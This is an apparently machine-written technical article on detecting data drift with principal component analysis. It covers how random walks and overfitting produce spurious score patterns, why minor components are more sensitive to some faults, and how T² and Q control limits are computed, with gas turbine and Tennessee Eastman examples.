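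Slow wear does not explain the 2015 results particularly well. The share of variation that the line leaves unexplained rose from 2% to 12% in one year. This could happen if the relation changed abruptly during the year, so that a single line had to fit two groups of records. A narrower range of loads could also raise the unexplained share. Plotting each record's distance from the 2011 line in time order would help identify the cause. A sudden step would suggest maintenance or a new instrument, while a steady slope would suggest wear, deposits or instrument drift.

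Rezazadeh leaves the cause open, listing weather, demand, grid needs and wear as possibilities. The data lack measurements that a proper diagnosis would need, including fuel consumption and compressor outlet temperature. Zheng and Rezazadeh (2022), in *Application of Neural Network in the Prediction of NOx Emissions*, are more definite, blaming "severe degradation" of the turbine for their neural network's loss of accuracy. The network, trained to predict NOx from the 2011–2013 data, had an R² of 0.72 for those years, 0.35 for 2014 and 0.05 for 2015. A second network, trained on records from all five years, had an R² of 0.82 on records it had not seen.

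These results show that the old model failed and that recent data helped, but new parts or a recalibrated NOx sensor would have produced much the same results. The second network's score may also overstate its accuracy, because its training and test records came from the same periods.

Kaya and colleagues trained models on data from 2011 and 2012 and averaged the predictions. The mean absolute error for NOx rose from 5.5 mg/m³ in 2013 to 7.9 in 2014–2015, but the squared correlation between predictions and measurements barely changed, at 0.63 and 0.64. The predictions still rose and fell with the measurements about as well as before, so much of the added error was probably a fairly constant offset or a wrong scale. Zheng and Rezazadeh's R² is lower partly because it is also reduced by an offset. If NOx settled at a different level for the same inputs, that was a concept shift, which no plot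 of the inputs could have revealed.

Few other records are long enough to show how common such failures are. *Long-term Evaluation of Machine Learning Based Methods for Air Emission Monitoring* (Si, Wiens and Du, 2025) follows six NOx models for 28 months and reports that few studies run evaluations that long.

### Judging a plot by eye

A plot can reveal changes that a summary statistic misses. Suppose the scores on one component have mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference data. In the new data, half the records lie around −0.9 and half around 0.9, each group with a standard deviation of 0.44. The mean is still 0 and the variance is still about 1, so checking either would not detect the change, but a plot clearly shows the two groups. A plot also shows where the unusual records lie and when they occurred, which helps in finding the cause.

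Small shifts are harder to see in a plot. If a normally distributed score moves by 0.3 standard deviations, the old and new distributions overlap by 88%, and many readers would see no difference between the two clouds of points. A test comparing the average scores could easily detect this shift in a year of hourly data. But in a plot of only 20 records, chance gaps can make the points look like separate clusters.

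Two people may also judge the same plot differently because it doesn't show how large a movement must be to matter. An engineer who knows that the turbine had an overhaul in March may see a step in the scores that month where someone else sees ordinary scatter. Drawing choices also affect the reading, since large markers make clouds look more alike and stretching one axis exaggerates movement along it.

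Comparing two normal periods first, such as 2011 and 2012, shows how much difference to expect without a fault. A stricter method is to hide the real plot among 19 others with shuffled period labels and ask a colleague who has not seen the data to pick the odd one out. If the periods do not really differ, the colleague has a one-in-twenty chance of choosing the real plot. For hourly data, the analyst should shuffle the labels of whole weeks or longer blocks, because neighbouring hours resemble each other and shuffling single hours would make almost any real plot stand out.

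## Apparent drift that the method itself produces

Some of the patterns described above also appear when the process, the instruments and the model have not changed. The most convincing is a smooth curve that seems to lead from an old state to a new one.

### Wandering series

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the one before plus a random step. Slow measurements, such as the temperature of a large furnace, can behave much like one for hours or days. Suppose an analyst fits PCA to many variables that follow independent random walks. The variables have nothing to do with one another, yet the first two scores trace a clean arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out why. In outline, for n records of d variables, with d much larger than n:

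1. Record i is the sum of the first i steps, where each step is a list of d random numbers.
2. The scores can come from an n × n table instead of the correlation matrix. To fill in row i and column j, multiply records i and j variable by variable and add up the results. Apart from their scale, the eigenvectors of this table (after centring) are the scores.
3. The product of two different steps is close to zero, because positive and negative terms cancel over so many variables. The product of a step with itself is always about the same, say 1. Records i and j have their first min(i, j) steps in common, so their product is about min(i, j). The table now depends only on the order of the records.
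4. The inverse of this table has 2s on the diagonal (except in one corner) and −1s next to it. Multiplying a series by it gives twice each value minus the two neighbouring values. This turns a cosine into the same cosine times 2(1 − cos(πk/n)), which is about (πk/n)². The eigenvectors are therefore cosines, and the eigenvalues of the original table are about n²/(π²k²).

The k-th score of record i is then proportional to

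(1/k) × cos(πki/n).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the k-th component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component accounts for 61% and the second for 15%, or 76% together.

Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve. For the first two scores, the curve is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The path starts high on one side, reaches its lowest point halfway through the record and ends high on the other side (or the mirror image of this). It looks like a steady drift with a turning point in the middle. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the scores mostly differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines.

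Far fewer variables are enough to produce an arc. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plots random walks of increasing dimension. With 5 variables the path still looks random, with 25 variables and 250 records it begins to look suspicious, and with 500 it is plainly an arc. A commenter adds that the effect persists when there are many more records than variables. Years of data from a plant with a hundred slow sensors could therefore still produce an arc.

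Standardising the variables weakens the effect but does not remove it. In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) simulated 100 unrelated variables, half of them random walks and half pure noise. In samples of 1,000 records, the first three components explained 37% of the variance on average. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that the scree plot of such data also looks as if there were a few real underlying factors, so it is a poor guide to how many components to keep.

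Series that are not true random walks can also produce an arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated series in which every step pulls the value back towards the mean by a fraction α of its distance from it. Over 1,000 steps, the plots for α = 0.0001 were almost identical to those of a random walk. They began to differ visibly at α = 0.001 and were unrecognisable at α = 0.1. A disturbance to such a series fades over roughly 1/α records, so an arc is likely when that time is at least as long as the period analysed.

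### What frozen components change

The cosines appear when the analyst fits PCA to the same series that the plot shows. If the loadings come from reference data and stay fixed, the new data cannot influence them, so the method does not force the new scores into an arc. The scores may still wander, because a fixed weighted sum of random walks is a random walk. That movement reflects a real change in the model's inputs, but it need not have a single cause.

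Frozen loadings can also make continuing drift look like stability if the reference data wandered. Suppose the inputs are 100 independent random walks with steps of equal size. At the end of the reference period, the scores are about 1.4 standard deviations from the centre on each of the first two components, which is inside the 95% ellipse. Over a second period of the same length, the first score typically moves only about π/√100 ≈ 0.3 reference standard deviations further. The new scores cluster near one end of the arc traced by the reference scores, as if the inputs had stabilised, although every variable is wandering as much as before. This happens because the loadings describe the path that the reference data happened to take, and most of the new movement is in other directions.

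### Testing an arc

An analyst can quickly test whether a turning point is real by refitting on a different period. A false turning point lies halfway through whatever period the analyst fits, whereas a real event keeps its date. For data from January to December, the false turning point falls at the end of June. If the analyst drops January to April and refits, it moves to the end of August.

As another test, Onatski and Wang recommend routinely repeating the PCA on the changes from one record to the next. Hamilton and colleagues refine this by forecasting each variable from its own past and applying PCA to the forecast errors. With one-step forecasts, their criterion for counting components correctly gave a count of zero in every simulated sample, even with only 100 records. A component produced by a genuine common cause remained after a similar procedure with 24-step forecasts. When half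 the variables followed a shared random walk, the first component explained about half the variance in both the raw data and the forecast errors.

This test shows whether the variables move together. It cannot rule out a slow shift, which almost disappears in the changes between neighbouring records.

An analyst can simulate a baseline for a particular data set by computing the steps between consecutive values of each variable, giving every step a random sign and adding the steps up again. This produces unrelated random walks with realistic step sizes. The analyst then runs the same PCA on them. If the real plot resembles the simulated ones, it is not evidence of a common cause. Shuffling the records would not work, because it removes each variable's gradual wandering over time.

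An arc can still contain a real event. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a study of small neural networks during training, found turning points in its score plots but treats them as meaningful only because the networks' error on a separate set of tasks turned at the same time. In a plant, a maintenance record or a step change in one of the original variables could provide similar evidence that a turning point is real.

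### Phantom oscillations and delays

Smoothness alone can create components that look like waves. Shinn demonstrated this in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), using signals that were smooth or were copies of one short signal shifted in time. In a comment on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording add that very different data sets can have similar components. A wave in the scores is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause.

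Shifted copies are common in plants, because a disturbance reaches each instrument at a different time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect for recordings of nerve cells. Suppose a pulse z(s), where s is time, reaches instrument j with strength aⱼ and a small time shift τⱼ. The reading is approximately

aⱼz(s + τⱼ) ≈ aⱼz(s) + aⱼτⱼz′(s),

where z′ is the pulse's rate of change. PCA can then find one component for the pulse and another for its rate of change, although there is only one disturbance. On the score plot, the pulse traces a loop, because the rate of change is positive on the way up and negative on the way down. It may look as if the process left its normal state and returned by a different route.

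To check whether delays caused the second component, the analyst can shift each series by its known delay and refit. If the component disappears, the delays caused it. Freezing the loadings does not remove the loops that delays produce, but past disturbances should have left similar loops in the reference data.

### Components that fit noise

A cloud may also contract towards the centre because the reference data had too few records for the number of variables.

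Suppose the reference data consist of 100 records of 1,000 independent noise variables, each with variance 1. The true variance is then 1 in every direction. PCA, however, picks the direction in which these particular records are most spread out, and with so many variables to combine, their variance in that direction is about

(1 + √(1,000/100))² = (1 + √10)² ≈ 17.3.

PCA did not use the new records to choose the direction, so their variance along it is 1. The reference cloud is therefore about 4.2 times as wide as the new one, although both come from the same distribution. This difference can also hide a real change. If the standard deviation of the new data doubled, the new cloud would still be less than half as wide as the reference cloud.

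Lee, Zou and Wright (2010), in *Convergence and prediction of principal component scores in high-dimensional settings*, give a formula for components that reflect real structure. Let γ be the number of variables divided by the number of records, and let λ be the component's true variance when the noise has variance 1. If λ is greater than 1 + √γ, the typical size of new scores is that of the reference scores multiplied by

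(λ − 1)/(λ + γ − 1).

If λ is smaller than that, the fitted component is essentially unrelated to the true one. For 1,000 variables, the formulas give:

| Reference records | Largest variance in pure noise | Shrinkage factor, λ = 5 | Shrinkage factor, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.3 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect with 100 simulated records of 5,000 variables, drawn from three groups. New records from the same groups fell much closer to the centre than the originals, with estimated shrinkage factors of 0.465 and 0.329 on the first two components. Assigning each new record to the nearest original cluster could easily have put it in the wrong group. Dividing the new scores by these factors made them comparable with the original ones.

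The formulas assume independent records, but neighbouring hourly records resemble each other. A sample of 10,000 hourly records may contain no more information than a few hundred independent ones, and in that case the shrinkage is worse than the table shows.

A more general remedy is to compare the new data with held-out reference records, whose scores shrink in the same way. Both the grey points on the plot and the variances for the ellipse should come from the held-out records. If the new cloud is still narrower than the held-out cloud, overfitting does not explain the difference.

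### Flips and swaps after a refit

Freezing the components prevents the next two problems, but an analyst eventually has to refit the components, for example after retraining the model on recent data. Scores from before and after the refit are not directly comparable.

One cause of apparent drift is that the sign of each component is arbitrary, so refitting can flip it. A day with an average score of 2 may have an average of −2 after the refit, which looks like a sudden jump on a time chart. Programs use different rules to choose the sign. According to *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (Lau, 2026), Stata makes the sum of the loadings positive, MATLAB makes the largest loading positive, and R's princomp function makes the first loading nonnegative.

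These rules do not guarantee a stable sign. In the gas turbine data, compressor discharge pressure has a loading of −0.03 on the second component. If that variable were the first column of the table, princomp would reverse the component, and warm weather would be at the bottom of the plot. A refit on slightly different data might change the loading from −0.03 to 0.03, and the plot would flip again.

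A component's arbitrary sign affects comparisons of loadings as well as scores. *ISO* (2026), which compares the weights of related neural networks, notes that a direction that has barely changed can appear to have moved a distance of about 2, because a unit vector and its opposite are 2 apart. Its remedy also works for PCA. The analyst takes the dot product of the old and new loadings and reverses the sign of the new component if the result is negative.

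Components with similar variances can also swap places. By North's rule, a common guide, the sampling error of a component's variance λ is about λ√(2/n) for n independent records. With 200 records, the error is about 10%. Two components with variances of 1.8 and 1.7 could then easily change order at the next refit, and the vertical axis of the score plot would show a different quantity.

Climate researchers often meet this problem when they use PCA to find recurring patterns in air pressure. *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data* (Shields, DeSantis and colleagues, 2026) examines two southern-hemisphere patterns whose shares of the variance differ by only about one percentage point in the observation-based data. In simulations from 17 climate models, the two appeared in the opposite order between 0% and 93% of the time, depending on the model.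 Chance alone would produce a rate of at most about half, so the highest figures suggest that in some models the second pattern really has the larger variance.

In monitoring, too, a swap may be an accident of sampling, or one source of variation may really have grown. Scoring the new data with the old loadings as well as the new ones will show which happened, because the old axes have not moved.

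Shields and colleagues describe automatic matching, which an analyst could adapt as follows:

1. Correlate every new set of loadings with every old set.
2. Pair each old component with the new one that has the strongest correlation, ignoring the sign.
3. Reverse the new component if the correlation is negative.
4. Inspect by hand any component without a clear match.

The last step matters because different similarity measures sometimes give different matches. When two variances are almost equal, there may be no clear match, because the new components can be any rotation of the old pair within the same plane. *Adaptive Kernel Selection for Kernelized Diffusion Maps* (2026) describes a standard solution, Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that brings the new axes as close as possible to the old ones. Any remaining difference means that the planes differ.

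T² and Q do not depend on the signs or order of the retained components. They do change if a refit replaces a retained component with one that was previously left out.

### Plotting effects

Even when the scores are correct, the way a plot is drawn can suggest drift. If the new points are drawn over a dense cloud of reference points, they hide its centre and leave only its outer points visible, so the reference data seem to surround the new data. Drawing all the points in random order, with small, partly transparent markers, prevents this. With tens of thousands of records, contour lines that each enclose a fixed share of the points are clearer.

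When two groups have different numbers of records, the larger one tends to look wider on a plot. The largest of 100 independent values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. A year of reference data will therefore extend well beyond an ordinary week of new data, and the new data will seem to have become less spread out. A small reference sample has the opposite effect, making a large batch of new data look too spread out. The analyst can plot the same number of randomly chosen records from each period, and repeat the draw a few times to see how much the plot varies.

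Unequal sampling in time also affects the components themselves. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* compared snapshots taken at equal intervals during training with snapshots concentrated near the start, and the score curves were fairly different. Similarly, if a plant's data logger stores one record a minute in normal operation and one a second during upsets, a minute of upset counts sixty times as much as a normal minute in the means and correlations. If the logger's settings change between the reference period and the new one, the cloud of scores can move even though the plant spends the same time in each state. Resampling both periods to the same fixed interval before computing any scores removes this difference in weighting.

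## Changes that the leading components do not show

The inputs can change while the plot of the first two scores stays almost the same. The leading components are the directions in which the reference data vary most, so a shift along them has to be large to stand out from normal variation. A much smaller shift is obvious in a direction where the reference data hardly vary.

### Why a small variance helps

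For the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9, the scores have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, so their standard deviations are 1.38 and 0.32. If one thermometer starts reading one standard deviation too high, both scores move by 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which is 0.51 standard deviations for the first score and 2.24 for the second. The analyst would have to average about 34 independent records for the shift in the first score to reach three standard errors, but only two for the second. The squared Hellinger distance between the old and new distributions is about 0.03 for the first score and 0.46 for the second.

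If the vessel itself gets hotter and both thermometers read one standard deviation higher, the first score rises by √2 ≈ 1.41, or 1.03 of its standard deviations. The second score does not change, because the difference between the readings is the same.

For any number of inputs, let δ be the list of shifts in their standardised means. The score on component j, with loadings vⱼ and variance λⱼ, moves by

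(vⱼ · δ)/√λⱼ

of its own standard deviations. When a single input moves by one standard deviation, the squares of these values add up to 1/(1 − R²) over all components. Here R² is the share of that input's variance that a linear regression on the other inputs explains. For the thermometers, R² is 0.81 and the total is 5.26, of which the second component contributes 5. A faulty sensor is therefore easy to detect if the other sensors predict its reading well. If they do not predict it at all, the total is 1, and PCA is no more sensitive than a chart of that sensor alone.

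The gas turbine data contain a more extreme case. In 2011, exhaust pressure explained 98.9% of the variation in compressor discharge pressure. In a PCA of just these two inputs, if discharge pressure alone fell by one standard deviation, the second score would move by about 9.5 standard deviations, compared with the fifth of a standard deviation calculated earlier for the first component of all nine inputs.

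### The argument for keeping minor components

Kuncheva and Faithfull (2014), in *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data*, recommend discarding the leading components and monitoring the minor ones, the reverse of the usual practice. Their argument concerns "blind" changes, whose direction is unrelated to how the data normally vary, such as noise from a failed instrument or one signal leaking into another.

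Three results have been proved for data with two components. If the mean moves in a direction chosen uniformly at random, the second component is usually more sensitive than the first. For the thermometers, it is more sensitive in 86% of directions. The second component also changes more if the cloud of points rotates, or if the standard deviations of both scores change by the same amount.

Kuncheva and Faithfull then tested the idea on 35 data sets with between 4 and 60 features, as follows:

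1. Draw 50 records as the reference window and fit PCA to them. Discard the leading components that together explain a chosen share of the variance, between 0% and 95%.
2. Draw another 50 records from the rest of the data and calculate a statistic that measures the difference between the windows.
3. Alter the second window artificially and calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 100 times, and the whole procedure 50 times for each data set.

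The statistic groups the records of one window into three clusters, then averages the squared distance from each record in the other window to its nearest cluster centre, scaled by the covariance within the clusters. The calculation is repeated with the windows swapped, and the larger result is used. A good detector gives higher values for altered windows than for unaltered ones.

One artificial change shuffled the values of randomly chosen features among the records, as if several sensors had begun to give random readings within their normal ranges. The other swapped whole columns, so readings appeared under the wrong feature. Compared with using the original features, detection was significantly better after discarding the leading components that held 90% or 95% of the variance, and significantly worse when keeping all the components.

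Kuncheva and Faithfull suggest that PCA may have distorted the clustering. But keeping every component only rotates the data, which doesn't change the distances between records or the scaled distances in the statistic. The cause may instead be numerical, since 50 records are too few to reliably estimate the covariance matrix of dozens of features.

Both artificial changes break correlations, which makes them easier to detect in the minor components. If someone shuffles one thermometer's readings, their distribution stays the same, but their correlation with the other thermometer's readings falls from 0.9 to about 0. The variance of the second score rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, while that of the first roughly halves, from 1.9 to 1. Swapping columns has a similar effect when it puts, say, a pressure where a temperature should be. The experiment supports monitoring minor components for broken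 sensors and mixed-up columns. It does not show that they are best for every shift, because it included no change in which the inputs moved together in their usual pattern.

In a second experiment, more relevant to someone responsible for a model, Kuncheva and Faithfull trained a classifier on each reference window and correlated its accuracy on the later windows with the statistic. Discarding 95% of the variance significantly strengthened the link between high values of the statistic and low accuracy in 26 of the 35 data sets when they shuffled values, and in 32 when they swapped columns. The link remained weak in some data sets, such as a set of spam emails with shuffled values, where the correlation went from −0.05 to only −0.16.

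### Which changes affect which component

Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, objects that these proofs assume changes in the scores, whereas the analyst is interested in changes in the original variables. If the standard deviations of both thermometer scores grow by 0.5, for example, the second more than doubles while the first grows by about a third, so this assumption nearly guarantees the proofs' conclusion.

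Tveten instead changes two standardised, normally distributed variables and works out which component has the larger Hellinger distance. For a positive correlation ρ, the results are:

- If one mean moves, or both move equally in opposite directions, the minor component is more sensitive. If both move equally in the same direction, the leading component is. In general, for shifts μ₁ and μ₂, the minor component is more sensitive when (μ₁ − μ₂)² > μ₁μ₂(2/ρ − 2). (The published formula has 4 in place of the first 2, an algebraic slip that does not affect the special cases.)
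- If both standard deviations change by the same factor, the components are equally sensitive.
- If one standard deviation increases, the minor component is more sensitive. If one decreases, the leading component usually is. The exception requires a correlation above √3/2 ≈ 0.87 and a standard deviation that falls below √(4ρ² − 3) times its old value.
- If the correlation changes, the minor component is more sensitive unless the correlation reverses its sign and becomes stronger.

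For the thermometers, the condition on the means implies that the minor component is the better one to watch unless the second thermometer's mean reading shifts at least 63% as far as the first's. The table gives squared Hellinger distances for several changes.

| Change in the thermometers | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| One mean rises by 1 | 0.032 | 0.465 |
| Both means rise by 1 | 0.123 | 0 |
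| Both standard deviations double | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| One standard deviation doubles | 0.040 | 0.187 |
| One standard deviation falls to 0.8 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.137 |

The fall to 0.8 is almost invisible in either score. The first score's variance goes from 1.9 to 1.54, and the second's stays at exactly 0.1. But the two scores become correlated, so the cloud on a score plot tilts. *Linear-time Detection of Non-linear Changes* (2015) makes the related criticism that methods that check each component separately treat the components as independent, so they may miss complex changes in correlation.

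For more than two variables, Tveten ran simulations with 20 and 100 dimensions. In each, he drew a random correlation matrix and changed the means, standard deviations or correlations of a random subset of variables. The changes had the same ranges as in the simulations by Bette and colleagues described earlier, which extend Tveten's simulations to several normal states.

On average, the minor components were the most sensitive to all three types of change, whether few or many variables changed. Bette and colleagues add that changes in standard deviation are almost impossible to detect in the leading components.

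Results vary widely around the averages, and Tveten stresses that the best component depends on both the correlation matrix and the particular change. The simulations also shift random subsets of variables, so they rarely produce an important kind of change, in which many inputs move in their usual pattern. In a plant, a few events may drive most of the variation, and a change in one of them has this effect.

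### Choosing components for the expected changes

Tveten and Glad (2019), in *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections*, let the analyst choose components by simulating the changes that seem likely:

1. Estimate the correlation matrix and its components from the reference data.
2. Describe the changes of interest, including their type, their size and how many inputs they affect.
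3. Simulate many such changes and calculate the Hellinger distance for every component.
4. Count how often each component has the largest distance.
5. Keep the components with the highest counts until together they account for a chosen share of the simulated changes, such as 90%.

The check then monitors the mean and variance of each retained score. It uses a likelihood-ratio statistic, which compares how well the data fit a model with a change at some recent time and a model with no change.

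Tveten and Glad tested this with 100 simulated inputs and 200 reference records. They set every threshold to give a 1% chance of a false alarm in 100 records. The table gives the average number of records each method needed to detect a change, using its best setting. The method in the last column monitors the means and variances of the original inputs, so it cannot detect changes in correlation.

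| Correlations | Type of change | Leading components | Minor components | Tailored choice | Original inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 27.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 15.2 |
| High | Variance | 198.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| High | Correlation | 50.2 | 10.8 | 22.4 | – |
| Low | Mean | 20.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| Low | Variance | 184.3 | 158.8 | 154.8 | 8.3 |
| Low | Correlation | 30.0 | 28.5 | 52.3 | – |

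When the inputs were highly correlated, monitoring only the two components with the smallest variances detected even small changes in the mean or variance of 2 of the 100 inputs within about three records. When correlations were low, the minor components lost most of their advantage, as the formula 1/(1 − R²) suggests. Charts of the original inputs then detected changes in variance nearly 20 times as fast.

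The tailored choice detected changes no faster overall than taking the minor components, and it was slower for changes in correlation. Its main benefit in these simulations was that it gave a reasonable number of components with little tuning.

It did better on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. Tveten and Glad used 52 variables, 500 reference records and 20 types of fault. To account for autocorrelation, they added the previous five values of each variable to every record, making 312 columns. They compared three versions of the tailored choice, each keeping about 20 components, with the 20 components that had the smallest variances.

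Using the 20 components with the smallest variances, detecting one fault took 758 records on average, out of a possible 800, while the tailored versions took between 10 and 20. Another fault took 723 records with the smallest components and between 10 and 15 with the tailored versions. These results show that choosing the smallest variances can be a poor rule on realistic data. They do not identify a group of middle components that are both important and sensitive to change, a possibility Kuncheva and Faithfull had raised.

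Tveten and Glad also ran a conventional check with the T² and Q statistics, where Q summarises the discarded components. The best tailored version was at least as fast at detecting 13 of the 20 faults. The conventional check also gave false alarms in 18% of runs, against a target of 1%, partly because its theoretical limits assumed independent records. When they used a very large set of normal data to set the conventional check's limits, the tailored method was still faster for 15 faults.

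### Load changes and faulty sensors

Leading components are most useful for detecting a change when one cause moves many inputs together. For example, if ten thermometers in a vessel have standardized readings and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, the first component has a variance of 9.1 and the other nine have variances of 0.1 each. If all ten readings rise by one standard deviation, the first score moves by 1.05 of its standard deviations and the others do not move. If only one thermometer reads too high by that amount, the first score moves by only 0.10 of its standard deviations, while the combined shift in the other nine is 3.0 standard deviations.

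A rise in load, warmer weather or a different mix of customers may be visible only in the leading components. Such a change matters if it takes the inputs outside the range of the training data. A single faulty sensor or two swapped columns are more likely to show in the minor components.

A fault in a single sensor can still lie mostly in the leading components if that sensor normally varies independently of the rest. Tamura and Tsujita, in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions and Sensitivity*, found an example in the Tennessee Eastman simulation with 16 sensors. Q was most sensitive to a constant error in a flow sensor with 4 retained components, to drift in one pressure sensor with 12, and to noise in another with 13. With 11 components, Q detected the flow error poorly because the retained components reproduced the false readings almost perfectly. T² with 12 components detected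 it well.

Common selection rules would have kept 2 to 8 components for that plant, so plots of the retained scores could easily have failed to show the two pressure faults.

Software often keeps only the leading components by default. Menelaus, a Python package for detecting drift, includes a detector based on *A PCA-Based Change Detection Framework for Multidimensional Data Streams* (Qahtan, Harbi and colleagues, 2015). The detector keeps the leading components that explain 99% of the variance and compares the distribution of each score between two windows. With 100 standardised inputs, the discarded 1% can contain nine components with variances of 0.1, any of which could be the difference between two thermometers' readings.

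When nobody knows what kind of change to expect, monitoring both the large and small components and reporting them separately is safer. The statistics program JMP can split T² into one chart for each group, and the two values add up to the T² for all components. An alarm in only one chart gives a first hint about the cause. Neither chart can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

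The model also affects which group matters more. A linear model that predicts 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ from the two thermometers changes its estimate by 0.5 if one reading rises by 1, and by 1 if both do. A model that predicts 5z₁ − 4z₂ changes its estimate by 5 if only the first reading rises by 1, by −4 if only the second does, and by 1 if both do. Regression on strongly correlated inputs can produce large opposing weights like these, and a shift in the second component then changes the estimate far more than an equal shift in the first.

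### Noise in the smallest components

The smallest components may describe rounding errors or chance features of the reference data. When inputs are highly correlated, the correlation matrix is nearly singular, as SAS's *The MVPMODEL Procedure* notes, so at least one eigenvalue is close to zero. This happens if a plant records the same temperature twice, once precisely and once rounded to 0.1 °C. The difference between the two columns is rounding error, with a variance of about 0.1²/12 ≈ 0.0008. If a software update starts rounding the second column to whole degrees, that variance rises a hundredfold. Monitoring the smallest component will probably trigger an alarm, although the model's predictions may hardly change.

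Small reference samples cause a different problem. PCA overestimates the largest variances in noisy data, as described earlier, and it underestimates the smallest. For independent noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, the smallest variance in the reference data is about

(1 − √γ)²,

where γ is again the ratio of variables to records, here less than 1. With 100 variables and 200 records, this is about 0.086. New records still have a variance of 1 along that component, almost 12 times as much, so a limit based on the reference variance would give constant false alarms. With 10,000 records the smallest variance is about 0.81, and the problem is minor.

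If there are more variables than records, some components have exactly zero variance. Kuncheva and Faithfull's sonar data had 60 features, so in a window of 50 records at least 11 components had no variance. They kept about 40 components on average, which may well have included some of those 11. *Linear-time Detection of Non-linear Changes* warns that PCA-based detectors need large windows for a stable covariance matrix, which delay alarms.

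Tamura and Tsujita tested their models on 10,000 normal records that they had not used for fitting. Some models with many retained components raised false alarms about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Doubling or tripling the alarm limits brought the rate below 5%. The faults were still detectable because their effects were much larger than the noise, but a subtle fault might be missed.

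Tveten and Glad allow for the estimation error when they set the threshold. They simulate new reference sets from the fitted model, refit the components to each, and find the threshold that gives the intended false alarm rate. For autocorrelated data, they resample blocks of consecutive reference records instead. Setting the limits from held-out reference data is simpler if there are enough records.

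Before fitting, the analyst should remove duplicate columns and any column that the pipeline calculates from others. If a total should equal the sum of its parts, an explicit rule can check this better than a component with almost no variance. The analyst can convert the standard deviation of each remaining minor component back to the original units and compare it with the instruments' precision. A component that varies by 0.01 °C is not worth monitoring if the thermometers are precise only to 0.1 °C.

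## Scoring single records against the reference data

Two statistics, T² and Q, can replace judgement by eye. T² measures how far a record lies from the reference mean within the retained components, and Q measures how badly those components reconstruct the record. The check computes both for every new record and raises an alarm when either exceeds its control limit.

### T² and Q

If the check keeps k components with scores t₁ to t_k and reference variances λ₁ to λ_k, then

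T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_k²/λ_k.

Because of the division, a score two standard deviations from its mean adds 4 to T² whichever component it belongs to. T² averages about k in the reference data.

Q is the sum of the squared differences between a standardised record z and its reconstruction ẑ:

Q = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (z_d − ẑ_d)².

This equals the sum of the squared scores on the discarded components, so its reference average is the sum of their variances.

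For the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9, suppose the check keeps only the first component, which has a variance of 1.9. If both thermometers read 2, then t₁ = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and T² = 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2. The reconstruction is perfect, so Q = 0. If they read 1.5 and −1.5, then t₁ = 0 and T² = 0. The reconstruction is 0 for both thermometers, so Q = 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. That is 45 times the normal average of 0.1, although neither reading is unusual alone.

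Each statistic misses some changes that the other detects. T² is zero, its most normal value, for the disagreeing thermometers. Q is zero whenever the two readings agree, even if both are ten standard deviations too high. MacGregor and Kourti therefore recommend charting both.

A high T² alone is typical of a change in load, and a high Q is typical of a faulty sensor, the same pattern as for the leading and minor components. Finding the responsible inputs requires other tools, such as contribution plots.

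Q does not scale the discarded scores, so the larger discarded components dominate it. If two discarded components have variances of 0.5 and 0.001, a shift of ten standard deviations along the smaller one adds only 0.1 to Q, which averages about 0.5 without the shift. A fault that appears only in the smallest components can therefore go undetected on both charts.

### Theoretical limits

If the reference records are independent and normally distributed, the limit for T² is

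k(n² − 1)/(n(n − k)) × F,

where n is the number of reference records and F is the chosen percentile of the F-distribution with k and n − k degrees of freedom. The formula allows for errors in the estimated means and variances. With 10 components and 50 records, the 99% limit is about 35, while with a very large reference set it falls to 23.2, the chi-squared value.

For Q, the usual choice is the Jackson and Mudholkar limit. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* gives the calculation:

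1. Add up the variances of the discarded components to get θ₁, their squares to get θ₂ and their cubes to get θ₃.
2. Calculate h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²). Raising Q to the power h₀ makes its distribution roughly normal.
3. Take z from the normal distribution, for example 2.33 for a 99% limit. The limit is

θ₁ × [1 + z√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁ + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h₀).

For the thermometers, θ₁ = 0.1, θ₂ = 0.01, θ₃ = 0.001 and h₀ = 1/3, so the 99% limit is 0.66. With only one discarded component, the exact value is easy to find, and it is also 0.66. The 99% limit for T² is 6.63. Two equal readings raise an alarm if each is at least 2.51 standard deviations from the mean, while two opposite readings raise one if each is at least 0.58 away.

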